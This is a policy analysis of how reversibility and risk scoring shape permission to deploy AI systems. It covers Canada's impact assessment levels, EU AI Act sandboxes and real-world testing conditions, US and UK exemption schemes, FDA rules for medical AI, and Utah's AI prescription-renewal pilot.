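| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
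| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The total, as a percentage of 169, places the project in one of four levels, and the level determines many of the department's duties. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The next table lists duties from the draft that officials prepared for that amendment, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

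| Level | Score | Final decision | Outside experts | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may decide | None | Assistant deputy minister |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | The system may decide | At least one | Assistant deputy minister |
| III: high | 51–75% | A person must decide | At least one | Deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | A person must decide | At least two | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

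The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* already contained the rule on final decisions and required no special approval for Levels I and II. The 2024 draft also proposed that staff at those levels check the system's quality and be able to override it. The most important threshold is between Levels II and III, because below it a department may let software refuse someone's claim without a person making the decision.

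### How much reversibility counts

The directive's descriptions of its levels suggest that reversibility determines the level. In the 2023 text, Level I decisions often have reversible and brief effects, while Level IV decisions often have irreversible and perpetual ones. The 2024 draft kept these descriptions and added the system's context and data. In May 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page also distinguished the levels by reversibility and expected duration. The May 2026 version of the page defines the levels by size of impact and treats reversibility and duration as factors alongside context and data.

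The new wording is closer to how the tool works, but the change may matter less than it seems. The older page also assigned levels by adding up points, on a scale of 126, so a decision with irreversible effects could already receive a low level if the project scored well in other areas.

In two risk questions from the spring 2025 questionnaire, published as the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), a department states whether the impacts of a decision are reversible, likely reversible, difficult to reverse or irreversible. It then states whether they will be brief, last for months, last for years or be mostly perpetual, and gives its reasons.

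The Secretariat publishes the maximum points for each area but not the points for each answer, though completed assessments show some of them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a project to reduce an Employment Insurance backlog shows one point each for the answers "reversible" and "brief" under the older scoring. If the remaining answers score two, three and four points, the two questions together are worth at most eight points, which is 6.3% of the older scale and, if the points are unchanged, 4.7% of the current 169-point scale. Moving both answers from the mildest to the most severe would add six points, or 3.6% of the current scale. Each level is about 25 percentage points wide, so this would change the level only for a project already near the border.

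The impact area, which covers reversibility as well as effects on rights, health and income, carries 52 points. A project with the worst possible answer to all twenty questions in this area, and no points elsewhere, would score 31% and land in Level II. It would need about 35 of the 117 points in the other areas to reach Level III. Many such projects would score them because they use personal data or rely on a model that is hard to explain. Even so, whether a person must make the final decision can depend on where the data came from, however irreversible the decision is.

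The Canadian department rated the effects of its Employment Insurance system as reversible, and the system was scored on that basis. But under the EU's Article 7, a decision that harmed a claimant's rights could not count as easily reversible. The department's answer is defensible if it refers to the payment, which an official can correct. It is harder to defend if some claimants fall behind on rent while they wait. The questionnaire allows only one answer for all claimants, so a department has to choose between the typical claimant and the worst affected.

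Uncertainty makes the rating more lenient. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments that don't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score, so a department that doesn't know whether it can undo a decision's effects would answer "reversible". The models imply the opposite, that harms which may be irreversible and slow to surface call for caution. A department could be tempted not to find out whether the effects are reversible, although it must explain its answers publicly and update the assessment on a schedule.

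Outside experts might correct an optimistic answer. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), reviewers first check the answers against the evidence to confirm the level, and they stop if the department needs to correct its assessment. But review is required only from Level II up. If a department's optimism puts a project in Level I, no reviewer has to look at it, so the check is missing for the most severely underrated projects.

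The questionnaire addresses withdrawal, which the reversibility question leaves out. It includes questions on whether a non-automated alternative is planned and available if the system is out of action for an extended period, and whether the project will have major effects on the number of staff or their roles. These are useful for a benefits office that might need its caseworkers back. None of the risk questions covers how long it would take to notice an error. The 2024 draft addressed this differently, by requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected impacts and human overrides and to act on what they find, but this happens after launch and doesn't affect the initial level.

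### How mitigation can lower the level

A department can reduce its risk score by taking precautions. The tool deducts 15% from the score if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), and nothing otherwise.

Without the deduction, a project with 90 of 169 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. With the deduction, it has 76.5 points, or 45%, which is Level II. The department may then let the system make final decisions, even though the consequences of those decisions are the same.

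According to the same page, carrying out the required measures "does not alter the impact level assigned to a project". This doesn't contradict the deduction, because the two rules apply at different times. The deduction depends on the department's answers about mitigation in the questionnaire. The directive requires the measures for a given level only after the tool has assigned that level, which can then change only if the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

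The department can do so before launch, because it must complete the assessment at the design stage and again before the system goes into use. A project could score 53% at the design stage, with too few precautions to qualify for the deduction. The department might then add an audit trail, consult more widely and improve its appeals process. If these steps bring the project to 62 mitigation points, the second assessment comes out at 45%, and the requirement for a human decision that applied at the first assessment lapses.

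At the design stage, a department can receive credit on some mitigation questions for what it plans to do, such as consulting particular groups. Before launch, it has to confirm that it has done it.

A lower rating makes sense if the precautions reduce the harm, and a fast appeals process does make a wrong refusal easier to repair. But the deduction is the same whichever mitigation points a department earns, and many of those points reward privacy measures, data quality or consultation. Because a department can miss up to 15 points and still qualify, it could earn the deduction with careful data handling while its appeals remain slow. The deduction changes a project's level only if its risk score is just above a threshold. It moves a project from Level III to Level II if the score is between 51% and about 59%, and from Level IV to Level III if it is between 76% and about 88%.

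One possible remedy is a floor that would put a project in Level III or higher, regardless of its other points, if the answer was "irreversible" and the harm was grave. A floor based on irreversibility alone would cover too many projects, since many trivial decisions are also irreversible. If software wrongly refuses someone a one-day fishing permit, that person can't get the day back, but the loss hardly justifies requiring approval by a department's top official.

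### Reversibility as part of severity

HUDERIA is a method for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. Assessors judge the severity of a possible harm by its scale (how grave it is for those affected), its scope (how many people it affects) and its reversibility (how far those people can return to their earlier position). They also consider how probable the harm is.

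The fishing permit would rate low because the scale is small, even though the loss is permanent. A wrongly refused disability benefit would rate much higher if the claimant might lose a home, and higher still if the same fault affected thousands of claimants. Reversibility here means whether the harm to the people affected can be repaired, so an office can't lower the rating just by showing that it can switch the software off.

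It is hard to judge how severe a harm to rights is, partly because the vocabulary is unsettled. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) points out that terms such as "risk to fundamental rights", "harm to fundamental rights" and "non-material damages" refer to similar things. Two assessors could reasonably disagree about how serious a privacy violation is in a way they wouldn't about a broken leg. HUDERIA is non-binding guidance, so a severe rating doesn't by itself stop anyone from deploying a system.

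The three-part test comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The official commentary tells companies to judge the severity of a human rights impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". The test was meant to help a company with many problems decide which to deal with first. It was not a rule for approving products, and a company can follow it and still sell everything it makes.

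The Guiding Principles also address how delay affects whether a harm can be repaired, which neither the EU criteria nor the Canadian questionnaire does. Under Principle 24, a company that can't address every harm at once should begin with the most severe and with those "where delayed response would make them irremediable". A benefits office that followed this advice would look first at refused claimants about to lose their homes, because back payment can still prevent an eviction this week but may not reverse one next month.

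## Trial permission: sandboxes and real-world testing

A system's rating determines what its provider must do before putting it on the market, but the provider may need to test it on real people to find out how it fails. EU law allows such trials. If the provider keeps to the trial's conditions, the test doesn't count as putting the system on the market, so the provider doesn't have to meet the full high-risk duties first.

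A provider can test an AI system inside a regulatory sandbox, on terms agreed with a regulator, or outside one, under conditions set by the AI Act. Only the conditions for testing outside a sandbox require that people be able to reverse what the system does. In July 2026, legislators extended testing outside sandboxes to cars and aircraft but did not include this requirement.

### How an EU sandbox works

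Each member state must have at least one national AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027, a year later than the Act first required. A state can share a sandbox with other countries or join an existing one. The AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, may also run a sandbox at Union level for the systems it oversees. These are mainly AI built into very large online platforms and systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a model developer's own chatbot.

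Articles 57 and 58 govern sandboxes, and their amended text appears in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. Participation is voluntary and normally free for small firms. A provider applies to the national authority, which must answer within three months. The two then agree on a sandbox plan covering the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. If the provider wants to test the system on real people, the plan must include that test and its safeguards.

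The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the detailed rules, lists the minimum criteria for choosing among applicants. They are the applicant's need for help, how much regulators would learn, the public benefit, the proposal's maturity and economic viability, and how innovative the system is. An authority could add the risk of irreversible harm, but the draft doesn't require it to. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) objected to the viability criterion because authorities may find it impossible to assess. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, reports that the Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules in April 2026.

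Article 58 sets no maximum length for a project. A project may last as long as suits its complexity and scale, and the authority can extend it. Under the draft, every plan needs an end date, and the authority also considers its own capacity and how many legal requirements the project covers. The authority doesn't have to consider how long errors take to appear. It could agree to a three-month test of a benefits system whose appeals take a year, and the test would end before appeals revealed most of the wrong refusals.

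If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the participant and the authority must find a way to reduce it. If they can't, the authority may temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the firm's participation, and must inform the AI Office. The draft would also let the authority stop a project when a participant breaches the plan. Article 57 does not require anyone to revisit decisions the system has already made, so any remedy for them has to come from the plan or from a claim for damages.

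A participant remains liable for damage to other people, but it can't be fined under the AI Act for what happens in the sandbox if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. It is also protected from fines under other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance. This is a reasonable exchange when the participant can afford to pay damages. But Articles 57 and 58 don't require insurance, and they favour small firms, which are the least likely to be able to compensate many people at once.

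### What a participant gains at the end

A participant leaving the sandbox can ask the authority for written proof of what it did successfully, and the authority also writes an exit report on the results. The firm can use both documents to show that it complies with the Act. Other authorities and assessment bodies must take them positively into account and speed up their checks "to a reasonable extent".

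The sandbox documents don't give a provider permission to sell its system. The European Commission's draft states that leaving a sandbox is neither an approval nor grounds for presuming that the system complies. This prevents a short, friendly trial from serving as a certificate, but it also means a bad result doesn't block a launch. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks its own compliance, so a firm whose test went badly could still conclude that its system was ready. A market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, could later ask for the sandbox's records and intervene.

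Guerreiro and colleagues favour a limited release followed by a regulator's decision. An EU sandbox provides the limited release but usually not the decision. The public may not learn the result, because the authority can publish the full exit report only if the provider agrees.

### The conditions for testing outside a sandbox

A provider that doesn't want to join a sandbox can test a high-risk system under Article 60. Until July 2026, this covered only the uses listed in Annex III. The amendment added the products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The eleven conditions, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, all have to hold:

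- (a) The provider writes a testing plan and submits it to the market surveillance authority.
- (b) The authority approves the test and the plan. Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless national law doesn't recognise approval by silence.
- (c) The provider registers the test, normally in an EU database. Police and migration tests go into a non-public section, and separate arrangements cover critical infrastructure.
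- (d) The provider is based in the EU or has a legal representative there.
- (e) Data from the test leave the EU only with the safeguards that EU law requires.
- (f) The test lasts no longer than it needs to, and at most six months. The provider can add another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.
- (g) People who are vulnerable because of age or disability have appropriate protection.
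- (h) Any organisation that uses the system in the test has the information it needs, and a written agreement divides responsibilities between it and the provider.
- (i) The people taking part have given informed consent. The police may test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on those people, and the police must delete their data afterwards.
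- (j) Qualified people with enough training and authority oversee the test.
- (k) People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions.

Once the test is running, participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and can have their personal data deleted. Inspectors may arrive unannounced. If a serious incident occurs, the provider must report it and immediately reduce the danger or, failing that, suspend or end the test. The provider must also have a procedure for promptly recalling the system, and it is liable for any damage.

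Condition (f) is weaker than it looks, because the second six months require only a notification. The 30-day rule in (b) can also let testing go ahead because an overworked authority did not review it in time. A provider that has misjudged whether its outputs are reversible could then begin testing without any official having checked.

The test rules have applied since August 2026, but the high-risk duties for Annex III uses begin only in December 2027. Until then, the AI Act may set stricter conditions for a trial than for a full launch. A firm that finds Article 60 inconvenient may be able to skip the trial and launch its system, subject to data protection, discrimination and other existing law.

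### What "reversed and disregarded" requires

Condition (k) bars a provider from running a test under Article 60 if nobody can reverse the outputs, however useful the test would be. Under Article 7, reversibility is only one of eleven factors.

Article 7 also applies reversibility to outcomes, while condition (k) applies it to outputs. If (k) used Article 7's standard, under which no harm to health, safety or fundamental rights counts as easily reversible, hardly any high-risk system would qualify. The more workable reading of (k) is that someone must be able to ignore a recommendation, or cancel and replace a decision.

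A benefits system can meet that standard fairly easily. In the most cautious trial, caseworkers decide every claim as before while the software produces its own answers in the background. Researchers can then compare the two, and the software's mistakes affect nobody. But this test doesn't show whether caseworkers would start to trust the software too much, which could be the more serious problem once the software is in normal use.

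A provider could also let the software issue refusals that a caseworker can later overturn. This arguably satisfies (k), but it protects claimants only if someone notices the mistakes. Suppose the software decides 100 claims a day and wrongly refuses one of them. If nobody notices these errors during the six months, about 180 people will have lost money, even though every refusal could have been overturned.

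The word "effectively" lets an authority ask for more. It could require a second caseworker to check every refusal within a week, so that errors are found while back payment can still prevent most of the damage. It could also let the system decide claims only in the first month, leaving the rest of the test to track those claims. That would allow more time for slow appeals than six months of new decisions would, although even a test extended to a full year would miss some of them.

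The condition affects the newly added Section A products unevenly. A doctor can disregard software's reading of a scan, but a surgeon can't reverse a cut that a robot has made. A provider could perhaps test the robot's planning software if the surgeon can reject each proposed movement, but not a robot that cuts on its own.

### Why cars and aircraft have different rules

Before the July 2026 amendment, Article 60 did not cover real-world testing of the products in Section B of Annex I, such as cars and aircraft. The Commission first proposed voluntary written agreements between itself and interested member states, as described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission proposes expansion of AI regulatory sandboxes and real world testing*. Legislators chose national frameworks instead. Under the new *Article 60a*, a member state may allow these tests if it adopts a framework for them and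 notifies the Commission before putting it into effect.

Each framework must ensure compliance with "Article 60(2), (3), (4)(d)-(j) and (5)-(9)", as listed in the European Union's Official Journal. The list omits point (4)(k), so a provider can test a driving system without showing that anyone could reverse its decisions.

The list also leaves out (a) to (c). The first two are replaced by a stricter rule, which requires the provider and the authority to agree on a testing plan and does not count silence as agreement. Article 60a contains no replacement for the duty to register the test or for the reversibility condition.

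The amendment's introductory paragraphs explain that Section B products follow their own sector laws and that testing them should be possible, but they give no reason for omitting (k). The likely reason is that driving decisions can't be reversed. A safety driver can brake after a bad turn but can't undo it, so applying (k) strictly would probably have prohibited the tests that Article 60a was meant to allow. This is an inference, and legislators may just have wanted to leave the matter to sector law.

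The rest of Article 60's protection remains. A test can last at most six months, with a possible six-month extension. Qualified people must oversee it, and inspectors can check it. The provider must report serious incidents, pay for damage and be able to recall the system. Article 60a also requires clear accountability and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Sector laws still apply, but they are set aside as far as necessary to make the testing possible, so they are a less reliable safeguard than they first appear.

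Consent works less well on a road. A passenger can agree to ride in a test car and withdraw later, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of it has not agreed to anything. The Act defines the subjects of a test as the people who participate in it, and it is unclear whether that includes the pedestrian. Protecting pedestrians depends mostly on preventing crashes, and the most relevant condition for that is (j), on human oversight.

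A good argument for allowing these tests is that crashes are immediately apparent and an operator can usually ground a test fleet quickly, so a small trial can reveal common faults before many people are exposed. Even so, legislators could have replaced (k) with a condition suited to moving machines, such as a proven ability to intervene before a dangerous action takes effect. Article 60a instead lets each member state decide whether to add such a condition.

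Machinery is now in Section B too, so a factory robot's AI comes under the rules without (k), even though some of its decisions, such as how to sort parts into bins, are easy to reverse.

The next table compares the three routes.

| | Inside a sandbox | Outside, under Article 60 | Outside, under Article 60a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Innovative AI systems | Annex III uses and Section A products | Section B products, if the member state allows it |
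| Permission | Agreed plan | Approved plan; silence may count as approval | Agreed plan |
| Time limit | Suited to the project | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six |
| Reversible outputs | Only if the authority asks for them | Required | Not required |
| Fines under the AI Act | None for following the plan and guidance in good faith | No special protection | No special protection |

A provider whose system fails condition (k) can therefore still apply to a sandbox, where the authority may accept other safeguards. That seems sensible if the authority supervises closely, since a sandbox gives it more contact with the project than a one-off approval does. It also makes protection depend on the authority's skill and staffing. (Section B products can use the AI Act's sandboxes only once the high-risk requirements are part of their sector laws.)

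### Sandboxes that waive rules

Articles 57 and 58 protect a participant from fines but, unlike the rules for some sandboxes, they don't authorise the regulator to suspend other laws that block a product. On 4 December 2026, EU governments agreed a recommendation on sandboxes in general, under which firms may receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the recommendation also calls for an exit strategy and for procedures to end experiments that fail or could cause harm. Although the recommendation is not binding, Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the Commission's September proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

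Texas has enacted an AI scheme centred on exemptions, and the UK government and a US senator have proposed others. In October 2025, the UK government proposed an AI Growth Lab, in which firms would test products under temporary changes to existing regulation, and it accepted evidence on the proposal until January 2026. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has provided the legal basis for a sandbox since 1 January 2026. In September 2025, Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would create a federal programme run from the White House. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

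| Scheme | Entry test | Duration | Rules waived | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act sandbox | Selection criteria and an agreed plan | Suited to the project, extendable | None; protection from fines | Written proof and a report, but no approval |
| UK AI Growth Lab, as proposed | A licence with safeguards; details left open | Time-limited | Selected regulatory requirements | The government could make successful changes permanent |
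| Texas | State approval, based on expected benefits, effects on the public and a plan to reduce harm | Up to 36 months, extendable for good cause | State licensing and similar requirements | Ordinary state law applies again |
| US SANDBOX Act, as introduced | An application that covers benefits, risks and safeguards | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Federal agency rules | Ordinary rules apply again, unless Congress or the agency changes them |

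Under the Texas statute and the federal bill, applicants explain how they will reduce harm, but neither makes reversible outputs a condition of entry. Both rely more on reporting and the power to remove a participant. In Texas, participants report every quarter on performance, risks and feedback from the people affected, and the state can remove a system that poses an undue risk to public safety. The state also can't waive the statute's bans, such as the one on AI intended to encourage self-harm. The UK proposal suggested making some protections, such as consumer and workers' rights, impossible to waive.

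A three-year Texas trial is long enough for many benefit appeals to finish, so the regulator could discover harms that a six-month EU test would miss. But the system would keep making new decisions throughout the trial. For harms that appear slowly, a better design would combine a long observation period with a limit on how many people the system affects.

A long federal waiver could be hard to end, even if it is temporary in law. A firm that has operated for up to ten years without a particular rule will have customers, staff and software that depend on the exemption, which is the kind of lock-in that Collingridge described. The UK proposal differs in treating a trial partly as a test of the rule itself, so a successful trial could change the law for everyone. A regulator would then need evidence about more than the participant's own product, because others who later operate under the new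 rule might be less careful.

### What sandboxes have achieved

Most of the evidence comes from finance. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016 and admitted firms in successive groups. *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2020) used this staggered entry to compare firms that had joined with firms that hadn't. Joining increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any capital by about 50%.

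Staggered entry makes this comparison more convincing than a simple before-and-after one, although the regulator chose the participants and may have picked firms that were about to do well anyway. A larger problem for judging a deployment gate is that the outcome measured is funding, which could rise just as much if the sandbox let harmful products through. Investors might fund a firm because its product is safer, because its legal position is clearer or because a regulator's attention looks like an endorsement.

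The Financial Conduct Authority's own *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two groups of firms. The regulator received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms went on to test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch. That figure alone doesn't show whether the regulator selected well and the tests improved the products, or whether the tests rarely stopped anyone.

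The same report describes safeguards that did address reversibility. Every firm needed an exit plan that would let it close the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible. Firms that used digital currencies to send money had to guarantee the funds and refund customers in full if the money went missing, so compensation was arranged before anything went wrong. Money is an easy case because a refund restores most of what the customer lost. The approach works well for a wrongly refused benefit if someone notices the mistake quickly, but poorly for an injury.

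AI sandboxes have produced few results so far. Spain's sandbox, the most advanced in the EU, opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Marcelin reports that the experience enabled the Spanish authority to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025. The guidelines help firms outside the sandbox, but they are evidence of what regulators learned about applying the law, not evidence that the sandbox prevented harm. Twelve systems across several fields would also be too few to show whether sandbox products later cause fewer problems than others.

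Critics doubt that the rest of the EU can match Spain. In August 2025, Spain had the only working AI sandbox among the 27 member states, five others were building one, and 16 hadn't announced any plans. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) names capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers as the three main challenges. It also says that AI sandboxes cover a much wider range of risks than financial ones, including risks to physical safety and fundamental rights. A regulator with expertise in payments may not know how to test recruitment software for discrimination.

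The postponement to August 2027 helps somewhat by giving authorities another year to hire and train staff. Countries can also share a sandbox, which would let a small state use a larger neighbour's experts. Neither measure makes joining a sandbox attractive to providers, who have to share information with a regulator and still don't get an approval at the end. Protection from fines should matter more to them once the high-risk duties apply.

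Firms may also look for the most lenient sandbox. The Act may strengthen this incentive, because participation in one country's sandbox has the same legal effects throughout the EU. In response, the European Commission has drafted common rules for selection, plans and exit reports. These would make procedures more alike, but the draft requires risk safeguards in a plan only where they are "considered necessary and appropriate", so two authorities could still treat the same system very differently.

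Authorities must submit annual reports covering incidents as well as good practice, which should provide better evidence. The first is due a year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens one right at the 2027 deadline will report in August 2028. Under the draft, following up on firms after they leave the sandbox is voluntary, so errors that take two years to surface may never appear in its records.

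## Authorising AI in medicine

Most sandboxes end without anyone deciding whether the product may be sold, but for medical devices a regulator usually does decide. In the United States, that regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. Some medical AI never reaches the FDA. Congress has exempted certain software that advises doctors, and in Utah an AI system has been renewing prescriptions since January 2026 under an agreement with the state.

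### How the FDA clears AI devices

The FDA starts from what the maker says the product is for. A program sold to move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue and the same program sold to read scans without a radiologist would be different devices for its purposes. It then places the device in one of three risk classes, and the class largely determines the route to market. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* names the three routes:

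- 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most AI devices have taken this route, often without a clinical trial.
- De Novo authorisation, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk.
- Premarket approval, for the highest class, which requires evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

The highest class covers devices that sustain life, matter greatly for preventing harm to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. Reversibility isn't a separate test, although permanent injuries weigh more when officials judge risk. The FDA considers it explicitly only in its recall rules, which apply once a product is found to be faulty. A Class I recall involves a reasonable probability of death or serious harm, while Class II covers "temporary or medically reversible" effects and cases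 where serious harm is unlikely.

### Updating a cleared model

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply again. This rule suits AI poorly because a company may want to retrain its model every few months. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves a set of future changes along with the original device, and the maker can then introduce them without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

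A plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells stroke-detection software could get advance permission to retrain it on images from a new brand of scanner, provided the new version still finds a stated share of strokes. It couldn't use the plan to start detecting tumours, because that would change the software's intended use.

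The guidance recommends that the protocol cover monitoring after an update, but it isn't binding. The underlying law, passed in 2022, allows but doesn't oblige the FDA to demand performance requirements and notification when a device doesn't work as intended under its plan. The three parts don't include a way to return to the earlier version. The protocol should stop the maker from releasing an update that fails its tests, but the maker may not have planned for an update that passes its tests and then fails in hospitals.

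Returning scan-reading software to an earlier version is often technically simple if the maker has kept that version. It gets harder if hospitals have since bought scanners that only the new version supports. Restoring the old software also doesn't re-read the scans that the new version got wrong, so someone needs a record of which version read each scan.

The plan is a limit agreed in advance, like the speed limit Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, but it mainly restricts what may change, not how many patients the change reaches. A maker could follow its protocol and still update every hospital on the same night. Releasing updates to a few hospitals first would take little extra effort and would catch some of the failures that testing missed.

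### When advice to a doctor needs no clearance

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that law. The software has to meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other material such as treatment guidelines.
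- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Urgency matters because of the last criterion. A doctor choosing a blood pressure drug at a routine appointment can check the guideline and the patient's results behind a suggestion. There probably isn't time for that when a doctor has minutes to decide whether to give a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, so software for that decision is much more likely to count as a device.

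The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software for time-critical decisions as automatically failing the third criterion. The agency removed most of that language in 2026, but the National Law Review notes that the statement survives in at least one place, possibly by oversight, and that the agency added new wording on urgency. A company would be unwise to assume that its emergency product is now exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise concludes that the revision keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift.

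This gate depends on whether anyone can check the advice before acting on it. In the stroke case, that overlaps with reversibility, because the drug can cause a fatal bleed. But software that recommends removing an organ, which is irreversible, could be exempt if it works from written records and the surgeon has weeks to consider the advice.

A decent argument for this is that an error does no harm, reversible or not, if a competent doctor catches it. But it assumes that doctors use the time they have. A doctor who in principle has an hour to review the software's output may spend only thirty seconds on it when the waiting room is full. People also tend to defer to software, which is called automation bias. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) treats this bias as a central concern of the revised guidance.

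The exemption also removes a reporting duty. Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, but exempt software isn't a device, so its makers don't have to. The FDA therefore loses one of the main ways it might find out if doctors weren't checking the software's advice.

### Utah's pilot for renewing prescriptions

Utah's prescribing pilots remove the doctor from individual prescribing decisions. State and federal law technically don't let an AI program handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it didn't plan to intervene. The conditions on the pilots therefore come mostly from contracts between the state and each company.

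The first was with Doctronic, a health technology company, which signed in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose. A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. The system also checks a national record of dispensed prescriptions. If the case is complicated or the records conflict, it passes the request to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

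Supervision loosens in three phases. A physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision after it is made. From then on, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The company's proposal lists what it will measure in each phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI and, in the last phase, a customer satisfaction score. It sets no figure that the system must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) adds that the company must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins, so reaching the required number of patients is not enough to start phase two. The state still decides what counts as consistent safety.

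Withdrawal is legally easy because either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. But a patient who received a 90-day supply the day before would still have the pills, and someone would have to contact them.

### Which drugs the AI may renew

The agreement lists 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026).

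Reversibility explains little of this. The list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots but can cause bleeding in the brain, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeat but can cause dangerous rhythms. Refusing to renew one of these drugs can also do permanent harm. A patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke, so leaving a dangerous drug off the list isn't obviously the safe choice. The memorandum cites an estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year associated with people not taking their medicines.

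Ease of checking better explains why some drugs are excluded. A chat and a dispensing record can't show how well a patient's kidneys work, which is a reason to exclude drugs that require lab tests such as kidney function. A short course of antibiotics usually requires a new diagnosis. Controlled substances are excluded for a separate reason, the risk of misuse and addiction.

Even so, the list doesn't follow this principle closely. It includes metformin, five statins and the thyroid drug levothyroxine, although the same memorandum names kidney tests for metformin and liver tests for statins among the information the AI may lack, and also mentions thyroid tests. The state argued that it needn't require access to patients' full medical records because it had already excluded the drugs for which records matter most. The memorandum's concession that missing records matter most in the care of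 chronic disease weakens that argument, since the pilot covers chronic disease. The memorandum recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a clinician by video, and record why any of them declined.

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had objected to some of the drugs, and the state responded with proposals that depend much more on how harm develops:

- Remove flecainide and similar heart drugs.
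- Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and send any "yes" to a physician.
- For the same three drugs, limit the first supply to 30 days, require current laboratory results, and have a physician see the patient around day 90 and twice a year after that.
- Stop automatic renewal of short steroid courses, and require regular physician visits for long-term prednisone.
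- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician's visit at day 90.

A rule that ends the AI's authority at day 90 unless a physician has seen the patient addresses slow harms in a way a list can't. Falling potassium or thinning bone might not come up in a chat, but a test on a fixed date may find it before the damage is permanent.

### What the renewal pilot has found

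The company's physicians produced the figures for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. If that physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the AI's recommendations. Out of 100 requests, the AI would have recommended renewing about 72, including about two that neither physician would have approved.

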